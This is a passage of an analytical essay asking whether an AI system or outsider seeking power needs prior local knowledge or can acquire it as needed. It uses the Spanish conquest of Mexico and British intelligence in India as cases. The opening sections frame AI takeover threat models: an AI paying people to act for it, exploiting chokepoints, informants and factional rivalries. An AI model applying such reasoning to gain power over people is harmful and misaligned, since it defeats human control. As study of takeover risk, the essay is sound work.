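# Does strategic advantage require detailed local knowledge, or only the ability to acquire it when needed?

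## The two positions and how the cases will test them

Strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way against opposition, such as by taking a city, cutting off a rival's trade, or collecting a tax from people who don't want to pay it. An old question in the history of conquest and empire is how much an outsider has to know about a place before doing such things there. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because large language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, learn about the world mainly from text. Much has been written about presidents, central banks and large companies, but little about which officer a garrison actually obeys, which family in a market town lends money to the others, or who holds a grudge against whom. Long-tail knowledge consists of facts like these, which each concern few people or places and are rarely or never recorded.

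Suppose a very capable AI system, or a group of people using one, set out to gain power over others. Ignorance of the long tail of local facts might stop it, or it might get each fact when needed by searching, asking, paying or observing, which is acquisition on demand. The acquisition view is that this is enough, and the local-knowledge view is that it is not. Eight cases bear on the dispute, from the Spanish conquest of Mexico to an AI agent running a café in Stockholm in 2026. In most of them the outsider is human.

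### The acquisition view

A country may have tens of thousands of villages, but it has one capital, a few ministries that command soldiers and police, and a few banks that handle most large payments. These are chokepoints, meaning places, offices or firms through which so much passes that whoever controls them can block or steer the rest. Because many people depend on chokepoints, many people write about them. An outsider who has read everything in print therefore starts with good information about where control is worth most. Its information about the villages is poor, but on this view most villages will go along with whoever holds the capital.

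General knowledge about people covers part of what remains. An outsider who has never heard of a province can still expect its governor to have rivals, the rivals to want help, and the soldiers to want pay. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the conquistadors to argue that capable newcomers can learn about local power centres, norms and conflicts as they go.

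For the rest, the outsider can turn to local actors, the particular people or groups whose cooperation or resistance decides an outcome in one place. Some will be informants, who supply information out of conviction or in return for pay, protection or private advantage. Others will be intermediaries, who translate, advise, recruit or rule on the outsider's behalf. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI suggests that an AI system with a goal that money could advance would find some money and pay or persuade people to act for it, while millions of its copies worked around the clock. The long tail itself may also shrink if AI turns local know-how into something a head office can store and copy, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*.

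The outsider also needs only enough knowledge to beat opponents whose own knowledge is incomplete, particularly about the outsider.

### The local-knowledge view

Capturing a ministry achieves little if nobody outside the building follows its orders. On the local-knowledge view, control depends on particular local actors, such as the officer, the moneylender and the clerk who keeps the land register. Their loyalties shift, and no document records them. An outsider cannot easily question these people and cannot check what they say.

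The best-known argument for the importance of local knowledge comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) was answering economists who thought that a central board with enough data could run an economy. He argued that the data never exist in one place. A committee of experts might well have the scientific knowledge, but there is also knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a ship about to sail half empty. Different people hold these facts, in fragments that often contradict one another. They cannot simply send them to the centre as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and so lose details that a decision may depend on. The facts also go out of date. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs the argument, treats collecting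 knowledge and reacting in time as separate problems. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, with prices to keep his decisions in line with everyone else's.

The political scientist James C. Scott applied a related idea to the study of power in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He described the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, harvests, whereabouts or even identities. Scott calls a society "legible" when officials can read it from outside, and his later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) gives an everyday example of the opposite. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns have their own Durham Roads. Residents manage well with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher would not, so the state calls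 the road Route 77.

Scott judges whether a community has some protection from outsiders by asking whether a stranger would need a local guide. He thinks the Casbah's confusing streets helped the Algerian independence movement hold out against the French in Algiers. He also says that local elites sometimes deliberately kept their societies opaque to resist demands from above.

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words, even when they are willing to talk. Scott retells a story from medical training about a physician, around 1900, who diagnosed early syphilis with great success but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks before they all realised that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes. The tremor then became a standard symptom that any doctor could look for. Both positions can cite this story,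 because the physician could not explain his method when questioned, but careful observation revealed it. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* presents the same disagreement through a bank manager who perceives a borrower's posture and rhythm of speech as a whole, to which a planner could answer that a model trained on video and audio might detect the same cues.

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines applied Hayek's argument to its own industry. Its statement *The Future Worth Building Is Human* attributes the failure of central planning to knowledge that is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and predicts that any centralised intelligence that tries to gather such knowledge will have the same trouble. The company considers chess and mathematics different because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. It has a stake in this argument because its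 business is helping customers adapt models to what only they know, but others without that business make similar claims. Luke Drago, who writes about AI and the concentration of power, points out that internet text represents tacit knowledge poorly and that people tend to resist efforts to make them legible. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's argument that researchers decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations within small, closed groups, and that language models cannot currently access those conversations. Ruling cliques are also small, closed groups, and they have stronger reasons for secrecy.

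### From allocating resources to winning conflicts

Hayek's argument applies less easily to conflict than people who quote it suppose. He asked how a society can make the best use of resources that its members know about, for ends that only they know. By that standard every half-empty ship is a loss, but someone can win a conflict despite a great deal of waste. A navy that blockades a port does not need to know the best use of each cargo, and an army can waste half of what it captures and still win. An attacker may therefore be able to rob or wreck an economy that nobody can plan. *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, does not address this possibility when it says that an AI takeover is impossible because knowledge is dispersed. The economics blog Cafe Hayek, quoting the Thinking Machines passage from a Wall Street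 Journal report of 16 July 2026, drew only the narrower conclusion that AI cannot replace markets.

In another respect, conflict makes the knowledge problem worse than it is in Hayek's version. In his example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. Nobody is trying to fool them. But no price shows whether a governor is thinking of deserting, and he has excellent reasons to lie about his intentions. So the local-knowledge view does not depend on the economics of planning. It needs an argument about opponents, and Scott comes nearer than Hayek to supplying one.

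The economist DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, placed Scott's book in the long campaign against central planning by Hayek and other Austrian-school economists. Scott had already written that his case against certain states was not a case for unfettered markets, because large firms flatten local differences too. He also provided some of the best evidence for the acquisition view by showing how states changed societies until they could understand them. A land register that officials draw up for taxation largely determines who owns what once it has legal force. In Paris, where barricades had gone up nine times in the 25 years before 1851, the prefect Haussmann built new avenues between the outlying barracks and the rebellious districts so that troops could get there without going through the old alleys. The political theorist Levy (2010) sees this as a real difference between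 Scott and Hayek, because Scott's planners reshape society to make it knowable and often end up knowing much of what they need to administer it. Danzig, in *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues more generally that markets, bureaucracies and computers all process the world by first reducing it to narrow inputs such as prices, entries on forms or bits.

But reshaping a society takes time and power that the outsider must already have. Haussmann's works lasted from 1853 to 1869 and depended on an executive that did not answer directly to voters. Florence had less success in 1427, when it tried to record the names, ages, homes and wealth of everyone in its territory. Scott attributes the failure largely to foot-dragging by the Tuscans, who had little doubt about the survey's purpose. Making a place legible is therefore much more useful to someone who already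 controls it than to a newcomer trying to take it.

### Four aims

How much an outsider has to know also depends on its goal. If the goal is denial, it wants to stop others from doing or using something, as when a navy closes a strait or a government shuts a bank out of a payment network. The outsider then has to know where the traffic passes and whether another route exists. The loyalties of people along the way may not matter, but a long-tail fact, such as a back road known only to smugglers, would.

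Seizing means taking control of a place, an office or an asset. To do this, the outsider needs to know who guards it, how the guards will react, and who will obey the new holder afterward.

Extracting means drawing a continuing yield of money, goods, labour or information. It requires some idea of who has what and who can collect it. Scott found that officials without this information tended either to demand too much, which made people flee or revolt, or to miss revenue that was available. But rough measures can work well. France taxed doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917 because an assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking around it and counting them. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which damaged their health, but the state maintained its revenue by raising the rate per opening.

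Governing probably needs the most local knowledge of the four. It means making rules that people live by, settling their disputes and keeping services running. In Scott's history, early states sought only enough information to keep order, raise taxes and fill armies, and sought more when they set out to manage health, schooling and production. He illustrates the difficulty with the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly, because the work depends on improvisations that the rules don't contain. An article from the IMF (2025) describes a similar pattern in Soviet history, where planners could manage standardised operations but faltered when technology became uncertain and they had no benchmark for judging a factory.

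In practice, one aim leads to another. Whoever seizes a capital usually wants revenue next and then has to govern the country, so a single case can favour the acquisition view in its first month and the local-knowledge view in its third year.

### Five conditions for acquisition on demand

Asking works in some settings and fails badly in others. We can compare the cases using the following five conditions. These are not Hayek's or Scott's findings, though Scott's material suggests several of them.

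1. *A source exists.* Somebody knows the fact and can state it or show it. A colonel who has not yet decided whether to obey a new government cannot report his decision to anyone.
2. *The source answers in time.* *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that learning by investigation takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. A faster thinker still has to wait for the messenger, the harvest or the election.
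3. *The source has reason to be truthful.* An informant who earns money for every name has a reason to supply names, which is not the same thing.
4. *The asker can check the answer,* against a second source, a document, or a small trial before a large commitment. Scott warns that a stranger with no other compass is at the mercy of his local tracker.
5. *The source gains no hold over the asker.* An interpreter through whom every message passes has become a chokepoint.

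All of these are matters of degree, and how much harm a failure does depends on the decision it affects. A false tip about the price of flour does less harm than one about which house to bomb.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that gathering meaningful data takes bodily effort in the world, and that no AI system can do this on its own, however much computing power it has. Hired people could observe on an AI system's behalf, but the system would then depend on their honesty, on its means of checking them, and on their remaining replaceable.

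The list also depends on the outsider knowing what to ask. In the Malaysian village where Scott did fieldwork, large red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, let small black ants lay their eggs in dried palm fronds, then set the fronds against the tree. Within a week or so, the black ants had driven the red ones off. Scott doubted that any government farm adviser would have known the method. Most would not have thought to ask, even though a truthful source who wanted nothing in return lived a few steps from the tree.

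### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up figures helps show why the number of local actors matters so much. Suppose that a plan needs the cooperation of ten local actors, and that the outsider judges each of them correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of being right about all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Suppose the outsider instead consults three independent informants about each actor, each right with probability 0.8, and follows the majority. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total probability of 0.896. The chance of judging all ten actors correctly rises to about 33%. With five informants per actor, it would be about 55%. These gains depend entirely on the informants being independent. If all three belong to one faction and repeat the same errors,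 the chance falls back to 11%.

The calculation disadvantages the outsider by assuming that all ten judgements must be correct. A plan that works when at least eight of the ten are correct has a 68% chance without extra informants. A plan that depends on a single chokepoint needs only one correct judgement, which has an 80% chance with one informant and nearly 90% with three. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about which of these kinds of plan real struggles for power require.

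The relevant facts in each case are therefore what the outsider knew at the start, what it learned and from whom, how much its errors harmed it, and which of the four kinds of power it gained. A case supports the acquisition view if an ignorant outsider learned enough in time and could withstand its mistakes. It supports the local-knowledge view if an outsider had force, money and willing informants but still failed because it lacked knowledge that residents had. Eight hand-picked cases cannot establish how often either happens.

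## The Spanish conquest of Mexico, 1519–1521

Kokotajlo's main example of a successful newcomer is Hernán Cortés, who landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire inland and intended to take it. The Aztecs, or Mexica, drew tribute from several million people and ruled their empire from Tenochtitlan, an island city where Mexico City now stands. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521. Kokotajlo stresses that Cortés started out "knowing very little" about the country. He thinks an AI system that broke out of its training environment with only a few guesses about the world could likewise be dangerous if it learned well.

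Kokotajlo does not think that better weapons alone explain the result. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they would have known Mexico far better than any Spaniard did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered it. He guesses that they would have lacked practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, where they had learned when they could break their word and which outrages people would tolerate. Kokotajlo adds that he is no historian, that he had read only Wikipedia at the time, and that such cases cannot prove anything about AI.

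Several readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquest. Matthew Barnett, one of them, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had wrecked the Aztec and Inca chains of command, so their defeat is little evidence of what a small, clever force can do. Kokotajlo answered that an enemy reduced by 90% would still have outnumbered Cortés many times over. Barnett disputed that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps a tenth of its strength, because it may no longer be able to organise anything. Kokotajlo then added a caveat to his essay that limited the claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

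His notes on one of those books, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, explain why. He wrote down his predictions before reading the book, William Prescott's nineteenth-century history. From it he learned that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease also ravaged Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most important ally. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%.

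Cortés made his alliance with Tlaxcala in September 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, so disease cannot explain why he found allies, though it may explain a good deal about the siege of 1521. The story that he then spent months ruling through a captive Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, is more doubtful. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) describes a long tradition, led by Prescott, that follows the conquistadors' own stories and gives indigenous people only secondary parts. The historian Matthew Restall rejects the story of the captive Moctezuma. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's (2019) review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall thinks that Moctezuma was not a prisoner during those months and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities that added to his prestige.

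### How Cortés learned

Cortés spoke only Spanish. His first useful interpreter was Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck and lived for about eight years among the Maya of Yucatán. Aguilar spoke Maya but not Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and many of their neighbours. Then a Maya lord gave the Spaniards twenty slaves, including a young woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl. Nahuatl speakers called her Malintzin, and the Spaniards called her doña Marina. In every negotiation during the first months, Aguilar translated between Spanish and Maya, and Malintzin between Maya and Nahuatl, as the Center for History and New Media describes. Malintzin later learned Spanish and translated directly. Cortés relied on her translations and advice until 1526, though he mentions her only twice in his letters to the king.

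During those months nobody on the Spanish side could check what Malintzin said in Nahuatl, which could have given her considerable power, but she had little room to use it. *Contextualizing Malinche* (Wood, 2007) reviews a biography by the historian Camilla Townsend, which presents her as an enslaved adolescent with no choice about whom she served. She had no city to return to, and in her day nobody felt loyalty to the Nahuas as a nation. The conquistador Bernal Díaz del Castillo wrote that the Spaniards could have done nothing without her. Cortés therefore relied on translations he could not check, from an interpreter whose safety depended on his. He had found her by luck, since the lord who gave her away did not know that the Spaniards needed a translator.

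Cortés heard his first useful complaints through this chain at Cempoala, near the Gulf coast, where the ruler of the Totonacs told him how heavily the Aztecs taxed his people. By Díaz's account, Cortés encouraged the Totonacs to arrest Moctezuma's tribute collectors, then secretly freed two of the prisoners and sent them to Moctezuma with friendly messages. Within a few weeks of arriving, he was playing the two sides against each other. But he had heard mainly from the rulers. When he destroyed the statues of the gods at Cempoala, the commoners revolted. The anthropologist Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, interprets the revolt as a sign of a wide gap between the town's leaders and many of their followers.

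Cortés marched inland into Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him, though he might have expected Moctezuma's enemies to welcome him. Restall believes that Moctezuma's envoys had steered the Spaniards onto this route so that the fighting would wear them down, and the battles nearly destroyed them. The Tlaxcalans put a small party in their path, perhaps to see what the strangers would do. The Spaniards chased it and ran into a large hidden force. More battles followed, including an attack at night, when darkness took away the Spaniards' advantage of accurate guns and crossbows.

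Hassig, relying mostly on Díaz, counts more than 45 Spanish dead. About 250 Spaniards remained, not all of them fit, with some ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred indigenous warriors. The men were close to mutiny, but Cortés could not retreat, because the Totonacs would probably have abandoned a protector who ran away. Hassig thinks Cortés would inevitably have been defeated if the war had gone on. The Spaniards were losing in Tlaxcala despite having horses, steel and disciplined formations. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay had cited a military historian's view that these three things gave almost any Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas.

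A quarrel among the Tlaxcalans saved the Spaniards. Maxixcatl, whose province held the main market, wanted peace. His rival Xicotencatl the Younger, who commanded the army on behalf of his blind father, wanted to keep fighting. The rulers ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop, and he gave in only after one province and the allied city of Huexotzinco had withdrawn their soldiers. Cortés's weapons had kept him alive long enough for a faction to decide that he might be useful. The expedition's survival therefore depended on the kind of long-tail fact that proponents of local knowledge emphasise. But knowing about the rivalry beforehand would probably not have told Cortés what to expect, because the rulers made up their minds during the fighting.

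Peace with the Tlaxcalans gave Cortés much more than an interpreter could. Between 10,000 and 20,000 of their warriors joined him, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Carballo (2021) writes in *Native conquistadors* that they also provided food, a safe refuge, and knowledge of the terrain and of how armies in the region fought. Cortés also sent two of his own captains to carry gifts to Moctezuma and scout the road, and Bautista y Lugo (2019), in *Morir de mala muerte*, describes them looking down on the valleys around Tenochtitlan from the summit of the volcano Popocatépetl. Scouts could confirm the route, but they could not explain the Tlaxcalans' reasons for wanting him to take it.

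### Two massacres

Cortés's army turned aside to Cholula, a large city off the direct route to Tenochtitlan, and killed thousands of people there in October 1519. Cortés told the king that he had struck first to prevent treachery. The Historian's Hut's *Hernán Cortés’ Bloody Sack of Cholula* (2019) retells a version in which Malintzin found three witnesses, two priests and an elderly woman, who supposedly confessed that 20,000 Aztec warriors were hiding outside the city. Cortés then told his Tlaxcalan allies to attack if they heard a gunshot.

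Restall instead argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the detour and organised the massacre to punish Cholula, which had recently broken off an alliance with Tlaxcala and gone over to the Aztecs. In his account, the Spaniards took no part in the planning.

The surviving evidence does not settle the matter. The Latin American Research Centre at the University of Calgary reports that the archaeologist Geoffrey McCafferty compared a dozen accounts to see how they varied with their sources' loyalties. It also reports that excavators have found over 600 skeletons, presumably of victims. Diego Muñoz Camargo, who had married into the Tlaxcalan nobility, wrote a well-known Tlaxcalan version at the end of the century. The American Historical Association's *What Happened in Cholula* calls his account a very biased secondary source.

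In either case, Cortés was poorly placed to judge what he heard. If there was a plot, he learned of it through one interpreter, from frightened people whose story he could not test. If the Tlaxcalans engineered the attack, they used his dependence on them to strike an old ally that had deserted them. But any mistake did him very little harm. The people of Cholula suffered for it, and his army went on to Tenochtitlan.

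The Spaniards' actions in the capital did them much more harm. In the spring of 1520 Cortés learned that a Spanish force about twice the size of his own had landed to arrest him for launching his expedition without permission. He went to the coast with most of his men, defeated the force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom he had left in charge in Tenochtitlan, massacred nobles who had gathered for a religious festival. Alvarado later said he had acted to prevent a revolt, but the killings started one. The Mexica besieged the Spaniards, and Cortés was trapped with them after he returned. Moctezuma died during the siege, and that summer the remaining Spaniards fought their way out by night with terrible losses.

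Alvarado had lived in the city for about half a year by then and could watch its people every day, yet he either misread a festival or badly misjudged what they would tolerate. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors excelled at this sort of judgement.

The survivors fled to Tlaxcala. According to the early accounts that Hassig examines, Xicotencatl urged the other rulers not to renew the alliance, and they overruled him. If they had taken his advice, the campaign would probably have ended there.

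### Who was using whom

Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force for the final assault, which began in May 1521, at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. By those figures, Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the attacking force. The ranges are wide partly because the conquistadors who wrote the reports wanted rewards. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* explains that they deliberately understated native forces in their probanzas, the statements of service they sent to the crown. The Tlaxcalans answered with their own pictorial record, which shows native warriors rescuing a wounded Cortés during the siege, a rescue his own account omits.

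The Tlaxcalans also had an interest in how people remembered the war. Carballo compares two indigenous pictures of the first meeting in 1519. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which Muñoz Camargo took to Spain to present to the king, shows local people giving Cortés turkeys and other food. A map by the neighbouring Otomi people shows horsemen cutting off heads. By the time these pictures existed, Tlaxcala was claiming unbroken loyalty to bargain for privileges. The rulers of Huejotzingo (Hassig's Huexotzinco) told the king in 1560 that they had never abandoned the Spaniards, and listed the later campaigns in which they had fought. Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces this account from Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

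Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck reviews, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans, in which groups such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards for their own political reasons. Dyck considers it misleading to ask how a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire, and historians have largely stopped asking. Townsend says the Spaniards became unbeatable only when thousands of indigenous fighters came in behind them. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves. He describes the siege as a war among factions of Nahuas, the Nahuatl-speaking peoples, in which leading families of Texcoco changed sides and joined Tlaxcala. On this reading, the Spaniards were auxiliaries in a war among Mesoamericans, and the people with detailed local knowledge made the important choices.

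After the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards in a battle on 30 June 1521, many of Cortés's indigenous allies went home, and he did not punish them. Yet he had the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl hanged. Díaz, writing almost sixty years later, says that another Tlaxcalan general told Cortés that Xicotencatl had slipped back to Tlaxcala to seize power. Hassig doubts that desertion fully explains the hanging, since Cortés hanged no other indigenous ally for leaving, and suggests looking at the rivalry within Tlaxcala instead. An informant's report against his own rival deserves particular suspicion, and Cortés had no independent source of news from Tlaxcala's council to check it against.

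Yet the Spaniards also brought things that their allies could not have supplied. A shipwright among them built a small fleet for the lake around Tenochtitlan, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been necessary for victory. The local factions did not end up in charge, partly because of their own ignorance. Tlaxcala's advantage in long-tail knowledge helped it win the war, but it knew little about its Spanish ally. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican powers usually taxed the cities they defeated and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans therefore seem to have expected the Spaniards to help them against the Aztecs and then behave much like other victors in the region. People who knew what Spain had done in the Caribbean might have guessed otherwise.

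Victory in 1521 also gave Cortés less than Kokotajlo's summary suggests. The Spaniards held the capital and could collect wealth fairly quickly because they kept many local rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Indigenous people still did most of the day-to-day governing. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. Restall lists the idea that the conquest was complete within a few years as one of his seven myths.

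### One centre or many

The existing tribute system suggests that Cortés succeeded partly because there was already a centre of power for him to capture. The Inca empire in Peru had an even stronger centre. Francisco Pizarro arrived there in 1532 with 168 soldiers, in the middle of a civil war. He had consulted Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Pizarro approached the ruler, Atahualpa, with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him prisoner. For months afterwards Atahualpa gave orders from captivity and his people obeyed them, so Pizarro needed to know very little about the provinces while he held him.

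Historians have to be cautious about the details. Dyck, discussing R. Alan Covey's history of the Inca collapse, notes that few people at the time recorded the last days of Inca rule, and that Spaniards who had not taken part wrote most of the printed accounts. But later events are clear enough to show the limits of a captured chokepoint. After killing Atahualpa, the Spaniards ruled through other Incas. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536. Restall thinks Manco would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces if other Andeans had not fought for the Spaniards. These Andean allies numbered fewer than 1,000 at first and more than 4,000 later in the siege, after two of Manco's brothers had changed sides. Spain did not complete its control of the region until 1572.

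Controlling Moctezuma was a less reliable way to control an empire than controlling Atahualpa. Even if Cortés did control him for a time, Moctezuma's authority did not stop the uprising after the festival massacre, and when he died the Mexica found a new ruler. Cortés had to come back and take the city by siege.

Yucatán had no emperor to seize and no single capital to besiege. Maya dynasties such as the Pech and the Xiu each held a fairly small part of the peninsula. Francisco de Montejo began his conquest in 1527, but he and his family did not found a Spanish capital, at Mérida, until 1542. Restall writes that the Montejos tried desperately to understand regional politics so that they could exploit a division like the one between the Aztecs and Tlaxcala. They had to settle for a series of alliances that were often unreliable, and they never controlled the entire peninsula. The last independent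 Maya kingdom, that of the Itza in what is now northern Guatemala, fell in 1697.

The highlands of Guatemala lie between these extremes. Alvarado invaded in 1524 with thousands of Nahua allies, hoping to find another rivalry like that between the Aztecs and Tlaxcala. The two large Maya groups, the Kaqchikel and the K'iche', had both already sent ambassadors to the Spaniards in Mexico City. Alvarado and his men turned them against each other, and against smaller groups, in a war that ravaged the region for the rest of the decade. An outsider can identify and exploit one large division much more easily than twenty small ones, because each small dynasty requires a separate judgement about who can be trusted.

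A commenter on Kokotajlo's notes also concluded that the Maya were more resilient because they were already fragmented. This is a reasonable reading, but the Spaniards might also have subdued Yucatán sooner had they wanted it more. It had almost no gold or silver, and many of Montejo's men deserted when they heard about the riches of Peru. Still, the Montejos had Cortés's example to copy and far more time to learn than he did, so a lack of information at the start cannot account for the delay. There was no single place where one success would have given them control of the rest. British officials later had the same problem in parts of Africa without a central authority.

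### What the 500 warriors show

Kokotajlo's thought experiment, which replaces the Spaniards with local warriors, changes several things at once. The expedition would lose its experience of earlier conquests, but also its resistance to smallpox, its claim to speak for a powerful king overseas, and the ships that kept bringing men and supplies. It would also lose its neutrality, since five hundred men from Tlaxcala would have had to seek help from cities with a long history of fighting Tlaxcala. Cortés had no past in the region, which may have made him easier to ally with.

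Even if Kokotajlo is right that the 500 warriors would have failed, this shows only that local knowledge and Spanish weapons together were insufficient. To show that local knowledge was unnecessary, we would have to imagine the reverse case, in which 500 experienced and well-armed Spaniards march inland with no interpreter, informants or allies. The war with Tlaxcala came fairly close to that, and the Spaniards were heading for defeat even with two interpreters and some Totonac help. Cortés's later expeditions to Honduras and California provide another rough test. He had more experience by then than in 1519, but Restall thinks that his incompetence was plain in both.

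The conquest therefore supports the acquisition view in a limited form. Cortés did not have to know Mexico before he landed, and by 1521 he had learned enough, or found enough people with the knowledge he lacked, to take Tenochtitlan. But he could use much of that knowledge only as long as the people who held it chose to work with him. In 1519 and again in 1520, the rulers of Tlaxcala had to decide whether to do so, and both times a powerful faction argued against him.

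## British intelligence in India, 1780–1858

Cortés found his interpreters by luck, but the English East India Company could hire people who already gathered news for a living. The Company, a London trading corporation with its own armies, took control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765 and was the strongest power in India by 1818. C. A. Bayly's *Empire and Information* (1996), the main history of its intelligence gathering, attributes much of this success to Indian spies, couriers and secretaries. In *All ears to the ground* (1997), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the historian David Arnold reports Bayly's view that good intelligence mattered as much to the Company as any military or economic asset.

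The East India Company relied on Indians partly because it had so few officials of its own. In the 1850s it directly ruled well over 100 million people with fewer than 1,000 covenanted civil servants, the senior administrators it appointed in Britain. In 1901, about 1,000 men in the successor service under the Crown governed some 230 million. Indians therefore collected most of the taxes and did most of the policing. They also made up most of the army that kept the British in power, with more than 200,000 Indian soldiers and roughly 40,000 British ones in 1857.

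### Taking over the Mughal system

The Mughal emperors, who dominated India before the Company did, appointed newswriters to report on officials and events in the provinces. Runners called harkaras carried messages and also spied. Educated secretaries called munshis wrote the letters, usually in Persian, the language of diplomacy. Rulers depended heavily on these reports and letters. In the days before the Maratha army's defeat at Panipat in 1761, Afghan patrols and their local allies intercepted all its letters to the Peshwa, who headed the Maratha confederacy of western India. Bayly mentions this in an earlier article, *Knowing the Country* (1993).

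According to Roque's (2016) retrospective review of *Empire and Information*, the Company's information about India before the conquests was patchy and mostly commercial. Between 1785 and 1815, the Company worked its way into the courts of north India and took over their couriers, writers and post routes. It did the same on a smaller scale in the south, where Colonel Fullarton obtained from a local raja a band of men who knew all the byways. The Company was hiring people whose profession was to know who was worth listening to at each court, so it did not have to work this out for itself.

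The Company also placed its own men at Indian courts. A Resident was a British official, generally an army officer, who acted as a broker between an Indian ruler and the Company's leaders, according to Asian Review of Books' *Empire of Influence*. Residents mattered because nearly half the subcontinent still had nominally independent rulers between 1798 and 1818, the period the historian Callie Wilkinson covers in *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*. Some Residents were little more than ambassadors, but the one at Delhi, which the Company occupied in 1803, effectively ruled in the Mughal emperor's place.

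A Resident usually knew less about court manners and politics than his munshi did. Wilkinson's article *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (2019) describes the resulting dilemma of how much a Resident could delegate to the munshi while still appearing to be in charge. Some munshis served for thirty years. Long service gave a Resident time to learn how far he could trust his munshi, but it also made the munshi hard to replace. Company officials worried, sometimes with good reason, that munshis would abuse their position. Abdul Kader Khan accepted a grant of land revenue from the ruler of Awadh, a large kingdom in the north, while working confidentially for the British Resident at that ruler's court. Even so, the Company seems to have preferred using his expertise to doing without it. In January 1815, during a war with Nepal, a British officer was still forwarding his memorandum on the borderlands.

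Wilkinson concludes that the munshis, rather than their employers, bore most of the arrangement's risks, including resentment at court. Like Malintzin in Mexico, many of them had tied their own safety to the outsider's success, so they had a stronger reason to be useful than to be frank.

### Two reports and what the Company did with them

In April 1799, the Company was at war with Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore. Its Resident William Palmer reported to Governor-General Wellesley that the Peshwa and another Maratha leader, Sindhia, were plotting to attack the Company's ally, the Nizam of Hyderabad, and join Tipu. Palmer had heard this from his munshi (secretary), who had heard it from a friend serving a rival power. The Company thus learned of a possible enemy alliance through a friendship between two Indian officials that no British officer could have formed himself. British troops stormed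 Tipu's capital on 4 May, before any such alliance had come to his aid, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the plot was real.

A report from 1808 shows how the Company tried to check what it heard. On 20 June T. Brooke wrote from Benares to N. B. Edmonstone, a senior official at the Company's headquarters in Calcutta, passing on a runner's news of a supposed intrigue against the Company. It involved Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Punjab from Lahore, and Amrit Rao, a Maratha prince whom the Company had pensioned off. Edmonstone could not question either man about such a conspiracy, but officials could ask whether the runner had made the journeys he described, from Lahore to Benares in 35 days and from Kabul to Agra in 38. Even in a straight line, each journey would have required him to cover about 31 km a day for at least five weeks. Bayly notes that officials doubted he could have travelled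 so fast but accepted that the routes were still open.

Edmonstone completed a memorandum on the story's credibility on 28 August, ten weeks after Brooke's letter. In December he forwarded the letter to Mountstuart Elphinstone, who was leading a mission to Kabul. So the Company neither acted on the report as if it were true nor discarded it. The following April it signed a treaty of friendship with Ranjit Singh. People who lacked local knowledge had sensibly used general knowledge to check the runner's speed, but this tested only whether he had made the journey, not whether the rumour he carried was true.

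### Where the Company had no network to take over

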